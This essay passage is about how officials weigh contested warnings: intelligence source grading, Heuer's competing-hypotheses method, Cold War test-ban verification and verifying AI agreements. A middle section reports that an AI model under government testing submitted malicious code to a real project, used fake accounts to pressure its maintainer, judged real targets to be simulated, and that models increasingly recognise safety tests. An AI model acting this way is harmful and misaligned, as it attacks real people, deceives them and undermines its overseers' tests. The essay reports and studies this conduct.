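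American officials divided the work in roughly this way over nuclear winter. The intelligence assessment of December 1984 traced the origins of Soviet research on the subject and how Moscow used it, but did not judge the theory itself. That month a National Research Council committee, which the Defense Department had asked to study the physics, reported that a large nuclear war might severely affect the climate of much of the northern hemisphere, but stressed that the uncertainties were very large. An official who read both documents could conclude that Moscow was exploiting a theory that might well be true.

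NATO intelligence analysts grade each report with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information, so a known liar's report can still be rated credible if other evidence confirms it. But US Army research in the 1960s found that the two grades usually rose and fell together, which suggests that people struggle to judge the source and the information separately. Giving each judgment to a different team may help, especially if neither team sees the other's conclusion before finishing its own.

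The two teams cannot work entirely separately. The team testing the missile has to rely on the engineer's word for anything it cannot retest, such as whether someone tampered with the original units, so somebody must combine the two teams' findings at the end. Both teams also report to the same government, so separating them would hardly have helped Stalin, whose officials were afraid to contradict him.

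### Heuer's table of explanations

Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who reviewed the Nosenko files, designed a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for comparing rival explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) sets it out in eight steps. Analysts list the plausible explanations and the evidence, then make a table showing how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation and try to disprove explanations rather than confirm them. Next they check whether their conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted. Finally, they report how likely each explanation is and name future events that would change their minds.

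For the engineer's letter, the table might look like this.

| Evidence | Real fault | Honest mistake | Enemy invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer sends a letter | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Enemy radio repeats it | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Her test log is older than any foreign mention of the fault | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| A second laboratory makes units of its own choosing fail | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |

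The minister can't tell from the first two rows which explanation is right, although they are the rows an accuser is most likely to mention.

*Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the checklist that ends Heuer's book, says that an analyst's list of possible explanations will often include deception by another country. Because a good deception leaves little evidence, Heuer wanted analysts to search for it systematically before rejecting that explanation for lack of evidence. The advice is reasonable, but James Angleton could have used it to justify suspecting Nosenko forever. Analysts therefore need to decide before they search which findings would count against deception.

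In a later handbook, Heuer and Randolph Pherson suggest asking whether the enemy has the motive and means to deceive, whether it has used such tricks before, how far it controls the source, and whether independent evidence agrees. In 1941 Britain had a motive, but the answers to the later questions would have counted heavily against the theory of a British plot.

Tests of Heuer's table have been disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the method with 227 people using evidence from sources of varying reliability, a task closer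 to the minister's problem, and again found no advantage.

One reason may be that the table leaves out how likely each explanation was initially. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the method can depart from the laws of probability when some explanations start out much more likely than others. In the missile example, an honest letter has a likelihood ratio of 9. An analyst who started with even odds would put the chance of a fault at 90 percent, but one who started from the fact that only a tenth of such missiles have faults would put it at 50 percent.

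In the study of trained analysts, simple arithmetic worked better than the table. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent. The minister could use the table to make sure nobody has forgotten an explanation, and then ask several people for separate estimates.

### Repeating the evidence at home

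A second laboratory can help the minister more than either technique. The nearest equivalent for AI is a government body that tests models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is stronger than its counterparts in the United States and China, and in July 2026 it observed misbehaviour directly while testing AI agents' hacking skills. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to AISI (2026). The attempt caused no harm.

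Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, which makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as one company's advertising or a product of its tests.

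Anthropic did its own analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training or been better at noticing a test. Repeating an experiment can therefore confirm what a model did without showing what it would do outside the test.

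Testing can also be dangerous. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have, and they used it to reach people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October.

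The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is smaller and less independent. It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Supporters of this arrangement think it could bring the center more influence and money. But if officials who want to dismiss a warning also control the testers, few people will believe a reassuring result.

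In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary programme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not released the programme's text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass.

China has detailed guidance but publishes few results. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national standards committee TC260, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, though China has not proposed the embedded monitors that Anthropic wants. China was also building a state-led safety benchmark in July. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators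 target large model risks* that the benchmark's subjects include data leaks and false answers, which are different problems from a model that attacks people.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them by the day of release. The companies may have tested the others privately. Chinese testers, like Western ones, also have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

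Any government can still run some checks without a rival's help, because several leading Chinese companies let people download their models. AISI tested the hacking skills of two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Chinese officials cannot download Mythos 5, but they can look for the same behaviour in Chinese models. If they found it, they would have a reason to act that did not depend on trusting an American company.

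### Test-ban verification in 1958 and 1986

Even when a danger is confirmed, the enemy still gains if only its rival halts. Governments can reduce that gain by having both sides accept limits and checking that they comply, the approach they took to nuclear testing.

In July 1958 scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They avoided the question of whether to ban testing. After seven weeks they agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, with inspectors to visit places where instruments had recorded an unidentified tremor. President Eisenhower then proposed negotiations, which opened in October.

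The agreement was based on little evidence, since the scientists had good seismic data from only one underground explosion. New American tests that autumn indicated that the network would leave many more small earthquakes unidentified than the scientists had expected. Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss the new data, and when scientists from both sides met again late in 1959, they could not agree on what it meant. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty of that August therefore left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

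Private scientists made the next attempt in May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests and was campaigning for a ban, so the project suited its propaganda. When the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, they made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions.

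The recordings were useful anyway. American officials had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, partly because they estimated the size of the tests with a formula based on explosions in Nevada. The rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves more efficiently, so the formula made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. The recordings supported seismologists who had been saying this. In 1988 each government measured one of the other's nuclear explosions at close range, and in 1990 they brought the treaty containing the limit into force with new rules for checking it.

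### Checking limits on AI

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with chips, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems in verification would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This preparation includes finding ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets, and building an incomplete system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

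*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists possible tools, including chip identifiers, logs of chips' activity and visits by inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could check each other, and assumes that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. This is realistic if leaders think AI will decide the balance of power.

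Small hidden data centres are the main gap in verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large ones, but a government could secretly develop better training methods on a small one. Inspectors might stop it from using those methods on monitored chips, but not on hidden ones.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these methods in about a year and later use them to help monitor an international agreement. But the methods were designed to enforce American export controls, so Beijing has reason to distrust them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its chips. China would find it easier to accept a system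 that both countries helped design and that also covered American data centres.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 requires much less of either country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the accompanying talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed procedure, an official who receives an alert might wonder whether it is a trick, as Stalin did.

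The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) names Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, among the participants, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the March 2024 statement. In Venice that September, the group called for research into verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 it called for limits on AI behaviour that governments could verify.

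These statements are good evidence that the concern exists in more than one country. They are weaker evidence that it is correct, since the organisers invited people already interested in the subject. An experiment that laboratories in both countries had run separately would be more persuasive.

### When working with a rival looks like guilt

Joint work can also give accusers names and photographs to use as evidence. Accusers cited Bernie Sanders's panel as part of their case that China was behind American warnings, because two Chinese scientists spoke at it. Scientists from both Cold War blocs had discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. In 1961 the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Linus Pauling published a staff study that treated the conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. In 2018 two House Republicans asked the Natural Resources Defense Council,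 the group behind the 1986 seismic stations, whether its work in China required it to register as a foreign agent.

The objection is partly right. A government such as China's can choose who attends meetings and punish people who say the wrong thing, so foreign participants may add credibility to an official position. But avoiding all contact would make mutual restraint impossible to negotiate, and it would not prevent accusations. Oppenheimer's accusers suspected him of following Soviet orders, although they could point to no joint project on the hydrogen bomb.

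Scientists can limit the risk by publishing their data and funding their own work, so that people at home can check the results without trusting the foreign partner. Governments can help by taking part openly, as they did in 1988. Rivals may also share technology if it makes the other side's weapons safer. Sheehan notes that the United States gave the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear explosions, but says no equivalent exists for AI.

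### What funding disclosure reveals

Funding disclosure lets officials check a claim about who sponsored a warning instead of guessing. This matters most when they have to rely on someone's judgement. Disclosure reveals less when donors pass money through other groups.

The rules can also punish people before anyone has proved a foreign connection. In 1950 W.E.B. Du Bois led the Peace Information Center, which asked Americans to sign a petition against nuclear weapons. The petition came from the international movement that became the World Peace Council, so the government had grounds to ask about a link. It demanded that the center register as a foreign agent, and the center closed that October. Prosecutors charged Du Bois anyway. In November 1951 a judge acquitted him because they had not shown that the center acted for a foreign principal, but the center did not reopen.

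Under Russian law, the authorities can list a group as a foreign agent without proving that it takes foreign orders. In 2014 they listed Ecodefence, which had campaigned against a nuclear power station near Kaliningrad. Its director left the country in 2019 after prosecutors opened criminal cases over unpaid fines. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that Russia had violated the freedom of association of Ecodefence and dozens of other groups.

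A government can require disclosure of funding without treating foreign money as proof of guilt. In 2020 the European Union's highest court accepted transparency as a legitimate aim but rejected a Hungarian law that presumed foreign-funded groups to be a threat. A fairer rule would also cover domestic and corporate money, and would reserve the "foreign agent" label for people who act at a foreign principal's direction or request. The reported wording of the US Justice Department's September 2026 notice lacks that condition. Under the fairer rule, the minister could ask the engineer, the missile's manufacturer and the head of the second laboratory who pays them.
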